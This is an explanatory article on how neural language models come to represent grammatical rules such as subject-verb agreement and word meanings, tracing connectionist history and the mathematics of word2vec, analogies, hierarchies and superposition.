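# How language models learn grammar and word meaning from text

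## What it means for a network to learn a rule

A language model is a neural network trained to predict a missing piece of text from the text around it, or the next piece from the text before it. Its designers don't give it grammar rules or a thesaurus, but trained models still produce mostly grammatical sentences and treat words with similar meanings alike. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists were arguing about whether a network can learn a grammatical rule decades before chatbots existed.

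Subject-verb agreement is the usual test case. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a good language model continues with "are" rather than "is", though nobody gave it a definition of subject, plural or agreement. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), which made this sentence a standard example, explains why the task is hard. The verb agrees with "keys", the head of the subject, even though "cabinet" is closer, and any number of words can separate the head from the verb. Linguists call an intervening noun of the opposite number, such as "cabinet", an attractor. According to *Under the Hood* (2018), a model that respects agreement has to detect the number of the noun and of the verb, store that information while processing the words in between, and work out which noun belongs to which verb.

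### From text to prediction

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that may have thousands of entries. These numbers start out random, so before training, "key" is no closer to "keys" than to "Tuesday".

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each position in the text has its own vector, and every layer adds to it. The numbers the network computes for a particular text are called its activations. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At the position of "cabinet", a head assigns a weight to each earlier position and copies in a mixture of information from those positions, in proportion to the weights. A head that gave "keys" a large weight could copy the information that "keys"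 is plural to the position where the model has to predict the verb. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at a single position, passes the sum through a simple non-linear function (replacing negative sums with zero, for example) and adds the result to that position's vector. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

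Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the text continues with "are" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; at 0.8, it is about 0.22.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the embeddings, heads and neurons. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure that made this practical in networks with several layers. A forward pass computes the output. A backward pass then uses the chain rule of calculus to find, layer by layer from the top down, how much a small change in each weight would change the error E. Each weight w moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

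Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε sets the size of the step. Their error was a sum of squared differences and a language model's is the logarithmic loss above, but the update works the same way. Nothing in the formula mentions plurals. Weights that help to carry plurality from a subject to its verb lower the loss in a great many sentences, though, and so gradient descent tends to strengthen them.

### Features as directions

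A feature is a property of the text, such as "plural", that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. To measure how strongly the feature is present, we take the dot product of the activations and that direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers of the two vectors and adding the results. For example, if activations had only three numbers and "plural" lay along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), activations of (2, 1, 5) would give a value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2 for "plural".

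| Word | Activation | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| keys | (3, −1, 5) | 1 |
| key | (1, −2, 5) | −1 |
| cabinets | (−1, 2, −3) | 1 |
| cabinet | (−3, 1, −3) | −1 |

The weighted sum separates the plurals from the singulars, which no single column of the activations does. The first number, for instance, is 3 and −1 for the plurals and 1 and −3 for the singulars, so no cut-off works. The sum also has the same value for "keys" as for "cabinets". A neuron in a later layer computes this kind of sum, so the rest of the network can use any information stored along such a direction. Real models have far more dimensions, and they can store more features than dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is known as superposition.

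### Where the idea came from

The idea that patterns of use can reveal meaning predates neural networks. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined a word's distribution as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs, and argued that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". His example was "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". The first two occur in almost the same sentences, except for sentences about the words themselves, such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor with a fancier title. "Lawyer" occurs in some of the same environments but is missing from many others, such as sentences about having one's eyes examined. Harris took the amount of difference between words' environments as a rough measure of how much their meanings differ.

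This is the distributional hypothesis. It is a claim about correlation, and Harris denied that the structure of a language matches any structure of meanings one to one. Textbooks usually credit the hypothesis to both Harris and the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote that you know a word "by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette reread both men's writings in *What company do words keep?* and found that their theories differ in many ways, and that only one of the theories is limited to relations among linguistic forms.

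Harris's method needed a linguist to sort the environments. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that a network could find useful categories by itself, in a domain small enough for Hinton to inspect the weights. He drew two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Twelve relationship words, such as "father", "aunt" and "nephew", gave 104 facts about these people. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the relative. For Colin and "aunt", the right answer was both Margaret and Jennifer. Every person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no hint that Colin was English or young. The 24 person units fed into a layer of only six units, too few to reserve one for each person.

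After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network got them all right, and several of the six units each encoded a recognisable feature. One separated the English from the Italians. Another marked the generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third marked the branch of the family. None marked a person's sex, which at first surprised Hinton. But each relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is female whoever's aunt she is), so the network didn't need the sex of the first person. He found the sex of the answer in a unit that encoded the relationship. The network had developed the features that helped it predict, regardless of which ones seemed obvious to a human observer.

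These features acted as rules through what Hinton called micro-inferences. For example, a unit might become active when the first person is old and the relationship holds between people of the same age, as "husband" does in these families. If the unit then pushes the output towards old people, it works as an if-then rule that applies to many facts. Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had held back, in two separate training runs. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple association between inputs and outputs would have failed, because during training the person in each test fact had occurred only with other answers. Eight test answers are very few, but the result is more convincing because the features visible in the network explain why it generalised.

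In the same year, Rumelhart and McClelland applied the question to grammar in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. Children learning English often begin with correct irregular forms such as "came", then say "comed" or "camed", and later return to "came". Psychologists had taken the middle stage as a sign that the child had acquired the rule "add -ed". Rumelhart and McClelland trained a single layer of connections from the sounds of a verb's stem to the sounds of its past tense. Their network went through a similar sequence, though it contained no statement of the rule. They compared it to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern can be described by a rule even though the mechanism that produces it, balls of wax pressing on one another, contains no such rule.

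They also tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training data. Of the 72 regular ones, it produced the correct past tense with at least moderate strength for 60. For "weep" it produced both "wept" and "weeped", evidence that it had learned minor patterns as well as the main one. It also made errors such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail".

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince answered with eight objections, including that the network could not represent certain words, that it could learn rules found in no human language, and that it failed at its own task of mastering the past tense. Their account of how a network might relate to a rule is more useful today. The network might implement the rule, as circuits implement a program. It might replace the rule, which would then be only a rough summary of what the network does. Or it might contain real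 symbol-like parts that differ from the ones a linguist would have proposed. Pinker and Prince read Rumelhart and McClelland as claiming that the network replaces the rule, and rejected that claim.

The dispute led both sides to make predictions, which McClelland and Patterson describe in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. The rule account predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that it applies uniformly whatever a verb sounds like or means, and that brain damage can disrupt it separately from the memory for irregular forms. The network account predicts the opposite on each point. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear which side had won, though the network's core ideas had by then spread through the study of language.

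The past-tense network had to be given the correct form of every verb. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network to predict the next word, so the text itself supplied the correct answers. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, and gave each word an arbitrary code that carried no information about its class. His network was recurrent, meaning that at each word it also received a copy of its own previous internal state. When Elman averaged the internal activations for each word and grouped the averages by similarity, nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. He then replaced "man" everywhere with an invented word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without further training, and "zog" took the same position in the grouping that "man" had held.

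Elman credited Tony Plate with pointing out a possible problem with this method. Words of the same class tend to follow the same words, so averaging over contexts could make them look alike even in a network that had learned nothing. This concern applies strongly to "zog" because training had never changed its own connections, so its place among the nouns must have come from the words around it.

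A harder test followed in 1991. Elman built sentences with relative clauses from 23 vocabulary items, so that a subject and its verb could stand far apart. After "boys who Mary chases", the network correctly predicted a plural verb. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to compare two sentences that the network had never seen:

- boy who boys chase chases boy
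- boys who boys chase chase boy

The activations for the two sentences stayed apart along the second of these directions throughout the identical words "who boys chase" and came together once the main verb arrived. This difference is a number feature in the sense defined above, and it lasted as long as the task required. However, in pilot runs the network failed when it was trained on the full range of complex sentences from the start, and learned only when simple ones came first. Its representation of how deeply clauses were nested also degraded after about three levels.

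### The poverty of the stimulus

Many linguists doubted that results of this kind could explain how children learn a language, mainly because of an argument associated with Noam Chomsky. In Lasnik and Lidz's (2016) summary, experience is far from enough to determine what speakers know, so much of that knowledge must come from biological endowment. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. A learner has to pick the correct generalisation from a set of candidates, but what the learner hears is finite and noisy, and fails to rule out most of the wrong ones. Children still settle on the correct one. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learning procedure could do this reliably, so, according to the argument, children must bring biases specific to language.

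The classic example is the yes/no question, in which "The man can leave" becomes "Can the man leave?" A child could conclude that English moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or that it moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results only for sentences such as "The man who is waiting can leave". The first produces "Is the man who waiting can leave?" and the second produces "Can the man who is waiting leave?" Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that sentences distinguishing the two rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children; their own count was 0.22%. Children nevertheless apply the second, structural rule consistently from about four and a half, even though adults don't tell them which strings are ungrammatical.

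Critics dispute the claim that the evidence is missing. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, examined four standard examples and concluded that none of them holds up. Elman suggested that if children silently predict what they are about to hear, every failed prediction is a kind of indirect correction. Defenders reply that the problem does not depend on any one example. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) holds that the problem follows from the basic difficulty of generalising from experience and is not specific to any theory of grammar.

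The key step in the argument is the one about general-purpose learning. If a network with no built-in grammar acquires the structural rule from the kind and amount of language a child hears, that is evidence against this step. Success after reading billions of words is much weaker evidence, since a child hears fewer than 100 million by the age of five.

### Three senses of having learned a rule

Elman wrote in his 1991 paper that "it is not obvious what is meant by a rule". In the broadest sense, a rule is any mapping from inputs to outputs, so every network has rules. The claim that a language model has learned the agreement rule can mean at least three more specific things, each of which requires different evidence.

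In the weakest sense, a model has learned a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. Linguists ask people whether a sentence is well formed, but a language model supplies only probabilities. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) points out that researchers therefore check whether the model ranks the grammatical member of a minimal pair above the ungrammatical one. However, several rules can fit the same behaviour. "Agree with the nearest noun" is not the correct grammatical rule, but it usually gives the correct verb form. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) reports that 95% of subject-verb pairs in a sample of Wikipedia had no attractor between them. A model could therefore follow the wrong rule and still predict almost as well on average.

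Sentences with attractors distinguish the two rules, and models do worse on them. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that the uneven errors may come from narrower patterns or surface heuristics instead of one general rule. In all the tests in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, handled plural subjects better than singular ones, although the rule applies equally to both. But people also often say "are" when asked to continue "the key to the cabinets", a finding from 1991 that *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) tries to model. Few would conclude that these speakers lack the rule, so errors alone cannot show that a model lacks it.

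A stronger claim is that researchers can recover the information the rule needs, here the number of the subject, from the model's activations. Elman's principal components are evidence for this kind of claim, as are probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained to recover a property from activations. Neither can show that the model uses that information. For example, when Elman's network processed one relative clause after another ("boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy"), it kept the clauses distinct internally, although the prediction task did not require it to. Harris made a similar distinction about people in 1954, when he wrote that a structure may really hold in the language, but whether it exists in the speakers is a separate question of fact.

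The strongest claim is that a feature carrying the information causes the behaviour, and continues to do so in new cases. Testing for causation requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. In the three-number example, subtracting twice the plural direction from the activations for "keys" changes (3, −1, 5) to (1.8, −2.6, 5). The dot product with the plural direction falls from 1 to −1, the value for a singular noun, while the third number, which distinguishes keys from cabinets, doesn't change. If the model then gives "is" a higher probability than "are", the feature influenced the choice of verb.

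The new cases must use words or constructions that were absent from the training text, which experimenters can ensure by removing chosen sentences before training. Hinton used an early version of this method when he held back some facts from training. A model can pass the causal test and still fail on new cases. For example, a direction might control the verb after "keys" and a few hundred other familiar nouns but have no effect after an unfamiliar one. The model would then have memorised a list of plural nouns without learning the rule.

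## Theory: how predicting words produces features of meaning

Elman's network grouped nouns separately from verbs, but a simulation can't show why prediction should have this effect in general. That requires a proof, and a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Much of the mathematics therefore concerns word2vec, a 2013 program that learns a vector for each word in its vocabulary from the words that occur near it. Word2vec has no attention heads and ignores the order of those nearby words, so theorists can work out almost completely what it learns.

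### From counts to dot products

The starting point is a measure of how strongly two words attract each other. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a word w and a nearby word c, called its context, is

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

where P(w, c) is the share of all word-context pairs in the text that consist of w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each of them. Suppose that out of a million pairs, 1,000 have "Canada" as the word and 2,000 have "snow" as the context. If the two were unrelated, they would meet in about 2 pairs. If they actually meet in 20, their PMI is log 10, or 2.30 (all logarithms here are natural). A PMI of zero means that two words meet exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means that they meet less often.

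Word2vec learns to distinguish real word-context pairs from fake ones, without ever calculating this number. It gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the word in a pair and one for when it is the context. For every real pair, the program makes k fake pairs by keeping the word and drawing a random context. The model's odds that a pair is real are e^(w·c), where w·c is the dot product of the word's vector and the context's vector.

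Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products are best for this task. With k = 5, the pair "Canada" and "snow" turns up 20 times as a real pair and about 5 × 2 = 10 times as a fake one. The best odds are therefore 2 to 1, and the best dot product is log 2 = 0.69. This equals the PMI of 2.30 minus log 5. The same reasoning applies to every pair:

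w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

So a program that only sorts real pairs from fake ones ends up encoding a table of PMI values as dot products between vectors. Mathematicians call this matrix factorisation, because the table becomes the product of two smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors.

The equation also suggests why words with similar meanings get similar vectors. If two words have the same PMI with every context, their vectors must have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors point in enough different directions, the two word vectors must then be identical.

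The same table also contains information about grammar, partly in its negative entries. Levy and Goldberg note that verbs rarely follow determiners such as "the", and that past-tense verbs rarely follow forms of "be" or modal verbs such as "can". These rare combinations help identify verbs as a class, but methods that replace negative PMI values with zero lose this information.

However, the equation holds only if the vectors have enough dimensions to set every dot product independently. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells, and they used vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers. Vectors that short can't reproduce the whole table, so what a model learns depends on which parts of the table its vectors preserve.

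### Which features survive

Word2vec's vectors solve far more analogies than the closest possible fit to the PMI table, which suggests that word2vec does not simply find that fit. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. On a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", word2vec solved 68.0% and a least-squares fit to PMI solved 8.4%. The PMI of two words that never appear together is minus infinity, so a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur.

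Karkada and colleagues then simplified the training loss so that they could solve it exactly. The simplified model factorises a close relative of the PMI table, which they call M\*. If R is the ratio inside the logarithm, P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)), then

M\* = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1)

| Ratio R | PMI | M\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 (chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
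| 10 | 2.30 | 1.64 |

The two measures are nearly equal when R is close to 1, but M\* stays between −2 and 2, so pairs of words that never occur together can't dominate it.

M\* has one row and one column for each word, and it breaks down into a sum of simple patterns called eigenvectors. Each eigenvector v assigns a number to every word, and it contributes λ v(i) v(j) to the entry for words i and j, where the eigenvalue λ measures the pattern's weight. For example, if a pattern gives large positive numbers to "naval", "artillery" and "enemy", it raises the entries for all pairs of these words at once. Karkada and colleagues proved that their model with d dimensions keeps the d patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues and discards the others. The coordinates of word i are then

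(√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i))

Each pattern becomes a feature, meaning a direction in the space of embeddings. The model can learn any rotation of the embeddings, because rotating them all together leaves every dot product unchanged. A feature therefore needn't match any single number in a word's vector.

The largest features of the Wikipedia embeddings were topics. The words closest to the first were names such as "jones" and "scott", which are common in biographies. The second feature concerned government, the third geography, and the eleventh in word2vec's ordering warfare. By the hundredth, the closest words ("northern", "worker", "oak") had nothing obvious in common. Factorising M\* without training a network gave vectors that solved 66.3% of the analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. This small difference suggests that the simplified theory captures most of what word2vec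 learns, although the proof covers only the simplified version.

### Why king − man + woman gives queen

Topics explain why "naval" is near "artillery", but not why the step from "man" to "king" should be the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gave exact conditions for this, assuming that the vectors reproduce the table perfectly. One condition is that a frequency-adjusted version of PMI has the same value for every pair in the analogy. But it is not obvious why real words should meet such conditions.

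*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the equal steps by assuming that a word's meaning is a list of yes/no attributes, and that each attribute independently affects which other words the word occurs with. In the simplest case, where half of all words have each attribute, agreeing on an attribute multiplies how often two words occur together by 1 + s, and differing on it multiplies this by 1 − s, where s is the attribute's strength.

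Take two attributes, royal and female, each with s = 0.5. "King" and "queen" agree on royal and differ on female, so their ratio R is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and

PMI(king, queen) = log 1.5 + log 0.5 = 0.41 − 0.69 = −0.29 (after rounding)

The full table is:

| PMI | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.81 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| queen | −0.29 | 0.81 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| man | −0.29 | −1.39 | 0.81 | −0.29 |
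| woman | −1.39 | −0.29 | −0.29 | 0.81 |

In real text, "king" and "queen" occur together more often than in this example. The value is negative here because the example has only two attributes. Each further attribute of the same strength that the two words share, such as being a noun or being human, would add 0.41.

Subtracting the row for "man" from the row for "king" gives (1.10, 1.10, −1.10, −1.10). Subtracting "woman" from "queen" gives the same four numbers. Both differences contain only the effect of being royal, because the effect of sex cancels out. Writing r and f for the two attributes, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, every entry in the table equals

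−0.29 + 0.55 (r r′ + f f′)

where r′ and f′ are the attributes of the second word. The constant is the same for all pairs and doesn't help to tell words apart. The remainder is a dot product of vectors with two coordinates, √0.55 r and √0.55 f. These place "king" at (0.74, −0.74), "queen" at (0.74, 0.74), "man" at (−0.74, −0.74) and "woman" at (−0.74, 0.74). Then king − man + woman = (0.74, 0.74), which is exactly "queen".

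This result depends on the logarithm, which turns a product of effects into a sum. Without it, the raw ratio R multiplies out to 1 + 0.5 r r′ + 0.5 f f′ + 0.25 (r f)(r′ f′). The last term is a third feature, the combination of royal and female, and it has opposite signs for "king" and "queen". In vectors built from the full table of ratios, the steps from "man" to "king" and from "woman" to "queen" therefore have a cosine of only 1/3, where 1 would mean the same direction. Analogies can still work if the vectors have too few dimensions to include the combined feature, which has the smallest eigenvalue. The compromise measure M\* comes much closer to PMI. The differences between its rows are (1.05, 0.91, −1.05, −0.91) for "king" and "man" and (0.91, 1.05, −0.91, −1.05) for "queen" and "woman". This near match is consistent with word2vec's success on most analogies but not all.

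Korchinski and colleagues tested these predictions on Wikipedia, using a 10,000-word vocabulary and a benchmark of 19,544 analogies in 13 families, including plurals ("hand" to "hands") and nationalities. Vectors from the logarithm were more accurate than vectors from the raw ratio, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

Korchinski and colleagues also removed the most direct evidence for each family by setting to zero the co-occurrences between paired words, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". Accuracy hardly fell. According to the model, this is because the feature depends on the whole vocabulary. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the table, and removing every pair that differs only in sex blanks just 256 cells. The other cells still show that "king" tends to appear near male words and "queen" near female ones.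 In a simulation with twelve attributes, analogies still worked even after they deleted 85% of the words at random and added noise.

### From word pairs to next words

A language model predicts a word from everything before it, so its table has a column for each context instead of each neighbouring word. Its last layer produces a vector h for the context, and the score of each candidate word is the dot product of h with that word's vector. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) found that the table this kind of model factorises after long training closely resembles a table of ones and zeros, with a one wherever a word has followed a context at least once. Before analysing the table, they centred it by subtracting each column's average.

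To illustrate such a table, suppose the vocabulary has four words and the contexts all have the form "The thing that can move is the". This example is adapted from one in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018).

| | can move | has roots | can fly | can swim | has bark | has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
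| salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After centring, the "can move" column becomes (½, ½, −½, −½). Singular value decomposition then splits this rectangular table into components, as eigenvectors did for the square one. Each component links a pattern over words to a pattern over contexts, and its singular value is its weight. The largest component separates the animals from the plants and has a singular value of √3, or about 1.73. Two smaller ones separate "canary" from "salmon" and "oak" from "rose", each with a singular value of 1. The first is larger because all six contexts help to tell animals from plants, while only two help to tell the canary from the salmon. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call these components concepts.

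Saxe and colleagues had already shown why a network learns the large components first. They studied networks with two layers of weights, no non-linear functions and a squared-error loss. In such a network, the strength a of a component is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. The correction to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so growth is slow while both are small and speeds up as they grow:

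da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where s is the component's singular value and τ sets the time scale. Starting from a tiny strength ε, the component needs a time of about (τ/s) log(s/ε) to reach full strength. With ε = 0.01, the network learns the difference between animals and plants in about 3.0τ and the difference between canary and salmon in 4.6τ. A network with a single layer has no such feedback, and all its components approach their final strengths at the same rate.

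The exact result applies to next-word prediction only with the squared-error loss. Language models use a logarithmic loss, for which the evidence is experimental. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences about animals and plants, and it distinguished the two groups by the 20th pass through the training data. It learned finer distinctions, such as which animals live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

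Most of the components they found in more natural text had no clear meaning on their own. But when they grouped words by the signs of their top five to seven components, recognisable classes appeared. In a simplified collection of children's stories, these included past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. The classes are mostly grammatical, and nobody had labelled them. A class of verbs can emerge the same way the class of animals does, because its members follow the same contexts.

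### Why synonyms end up close together

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg wrote that they knew of no formal proof that word2vec's training gives similar words similar vectors. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) provides a proof of this kind for models that predict tokens from their contexts.

Suppose "oculist" and "eye-doctor" are equally common and occur in exactly the same contexts. Then an accurate model must give them equal probabilities in every context, so their vectors must have equal dot products with every context vector h. The difference between the two vectors therefore has a dot product of zero with every h. If the context vectors point in enough directions, the difference must be zero, so the two vectors are identical.

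Real synonyms share most of their contexts but not all, so the theorem needs a measure of how much their contexts differ. Wang uses the Hellinger distance H between the two words' context distributions, which turns Harris's rough comparison of environments into a number from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). In a simple example, the only two contexts are "my eyes were examined by the" and "I telephoned the". "Oculist" occurs half the time in each, "eye-doctor" 40% and 60% of the time, and "lawyer" only in the second. H is then 0.07 for "oculist" and "eye-doctor" and 0.54 for "oculist" and "lawyer".

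The theorem bounds H from both sides:

√(1 − e^(−cD)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − e^(−CD)) + √(ε/p)

Here D is the squared distance between the two words' embeddings, ε is the average error of the model's predicted probabilities, p is the frequency of the rarer word, and c and C are positive constants that depend on the model. If the predictions are perfect, ε is zero. The left half then makes D small for words with similar contexts (at most 0.005/c for "oculist" and "eye-doctor"). The right half sets a minimum D for words with different contexts (0.35/C for "oculist" and "lawyer"). Because the theorem is about contexts rather than meanings, it also implies that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" have close embeddings if they occur in similar sentences.

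The guarantee is weak for rare words. For a word that makes up one token in 10,000, an average error of only 0.0001 makes √(ε/p) equal to 1. H can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The theorem gives the direction of the effect, but it can't guarantee that a particular model has placed a particular pair of uncommon synonyms close together.

In a simulation, Wang trained a small model on next-token prediction with a vocabulary divided into 16 semantic groups. The model received no information about the groups except the sequences. Groups that appeared in more different contexts tended to have embeddings that were farther apart. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the Spearman correlation between the two measures was 0.79, where 1 would mean that they rank the pairs in the same order.

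### Trees and circles

Yes/no attributes work well for sex and royalty, but many meanings are structured differently. For example, birds and fish are kinds of animal, and the months form a cycle. In 2026, two papers derived the layout of such words from co-occurrence statistics.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, began with WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of others. They found that the average co-occurrence of two words, measured by M\*, falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in the tree of these relations. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted curve was 1.967 e^(−1.235n) for words n steps apart. This gives 0.17 for flowers and trees, which are two steps apart through "plant", and 0.01 for flowers and birds, which are four steps apart.

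These numbers are enough to produce a hierarchy. For the four lowest categories (flower, tree, bird and fish), the largest eigenvalue is 2.16, and its pattern gives all four the same number. The next is 2.11, and its pattern separates plants from animals. The last two are both 1.80, and their patterns separate flower from tree and bird from fish. Nava and Wyart proved that, under mild conditions, broad divisions always have larger eigenvalues than the finer ones nested within them. They found the same order in word2vec embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, after leaving out words that had several senses within their sample. A model can therefore arrange its words in a tree without a special mechanism for categories.

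Months require a different calculation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and March, for example, occur together about as often as June and August. Whenever a table has this symmetry, its eigenvectors are waves. One such wave gives month m the value cos(30m°). Multiplying the table by this pattern gives each month a new value, which is a weighted sum of the values of its neighbours on both sides. Because the weights are symmetric, the new value is always the old value times the same fixed number, so the pattern is an eigenvector. The pattern sin(30m°) is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue, so the two leading coordinates of a month are proportional to cos(30m°) and sin(30m°), the coordinates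 of a point on a circle.

Years don't wrap around, so the same theory places them along an open curve with ripples. The slowest wave has the largest amplitude and gives the rough date, while faster waves add detail. The 2026 paper found these shapes both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The circle of months also survived when the researchers removed all the sentences in which two months occur together, as long as the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. As with "king" and "queen", many other words carry the same information, because much of the vocabulary varies with the season. Some features, such as the month, need more than one direction.

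### More features than dimensions

The features in these derivations are all perpendicular to each other, so a space of d dimensions can hold at most d of them. With superposition, directions need only be nearly perpendicular, which makes room for more than d features.

The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016. The probability that the cosine of a given pair exceeds ε in size is at most about 2e^(−dε²/2). A set of N directions contains about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that break the limit is at most N² e^(−dε²/2). It stays below one as long as N is smaller than

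e^(dε²/4)

With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24 and N is about 28,000. The space can therefore hold nearly seven times as many random directions as it has dimensions, with every pair within about six degrees of perpendicular. Doubling the dimensions to 8,192 squares N, to about 780 million. But for the 200-dimensional embeddings above, the same formula gives fewer than two directions. Superposition on this scale requires either many dimensions or a larger ε.

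The overlaps cause measurement errors. If 20 features are active at once with strength 1, measuring one of them with a dot product also picks up a little of each of the others, and the total error is typically about √20/64, or 0.07. An error of that size won't activate a later neuron that responds only above a threshold. If all 28,000 features were active together, the error would be about 2.6, well above the signal of 1. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the stored features apply to any given piece of text. Language meets this condition well because most sentences cover only a few topics.

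The calculation shows that there is room, but not that training uses it. The factorisation theories can't show this either, because they predict perpendicular components. Zhao and Thrampoulidis mention superposition in connection with their finding that single components are often uninterpretable. That finding would make sense if the largest statistical patterns were mixtures of the properties that people have names for.

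### How well the assumptions hold

The theory of next-word prediction assumes that training can adjust each context vector freely. It also assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, but practical models have fewer. The first assumption leads to a false prediction. Long contexts almost never repeat, so most have only one continuation in the training text. Contexts with different next words then share nothing that would pull their vectors together, so training should leave them all equally far apart, whatever the words mean.

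Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this with small transformers and an artificial language. Each of 800 inputs combined a unique number, a shade of a colour and a variant of a shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle". Each input had exactly one correct output, chosen from eight labels such as "red circle". Nothing in the outputs indicated that a red circle has anything in common with a red square. Yet early in training, the models' vectors for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue squares. After thousands of epochs, this arrangement faded towards the equal spacing that the theory predicts, especially in larger models.

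This is probably because a transformer can't place its context vectors freely. It computes them from the embeddings of the words in the context, so contexts with similar words tend to get similar vectors unless long training separates them. Large language models are usually trained on each passage only a few times, so they may never reach the later stage. If this is right, the architecture, which the theory leaves out, helps produce features of meaning, and they form more easily than the theory predicts.

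Treating attributes as independent is also an idealisation. Korchinski and colleagues point out that a word such as "bank" has several senses, which appear near different words, and that some attributes apply only within a category, as the difference between flowers and trees applies only to plants. Nava and Wyart's result suggests that such a hierarchy changes the layout without destroying it, but there is no comparable theory of ambiguous words.

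Deep networks probably rarely learn exactly parallel steps. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, tracked the cosine between such steps during training, using shape and colour in place of royalty and sex. In a solvable linear network, the cosine reaches 1 only if either the inputs or the training targets have no feature that combines the two attributes, like the combination of royal and female above. In an image network, the cosine rose, fell and then settled well below 1. They also proved that common non-linear functions make the steps less parallel, and found evidence of this in Gemma 4, a more recent language model from Google.

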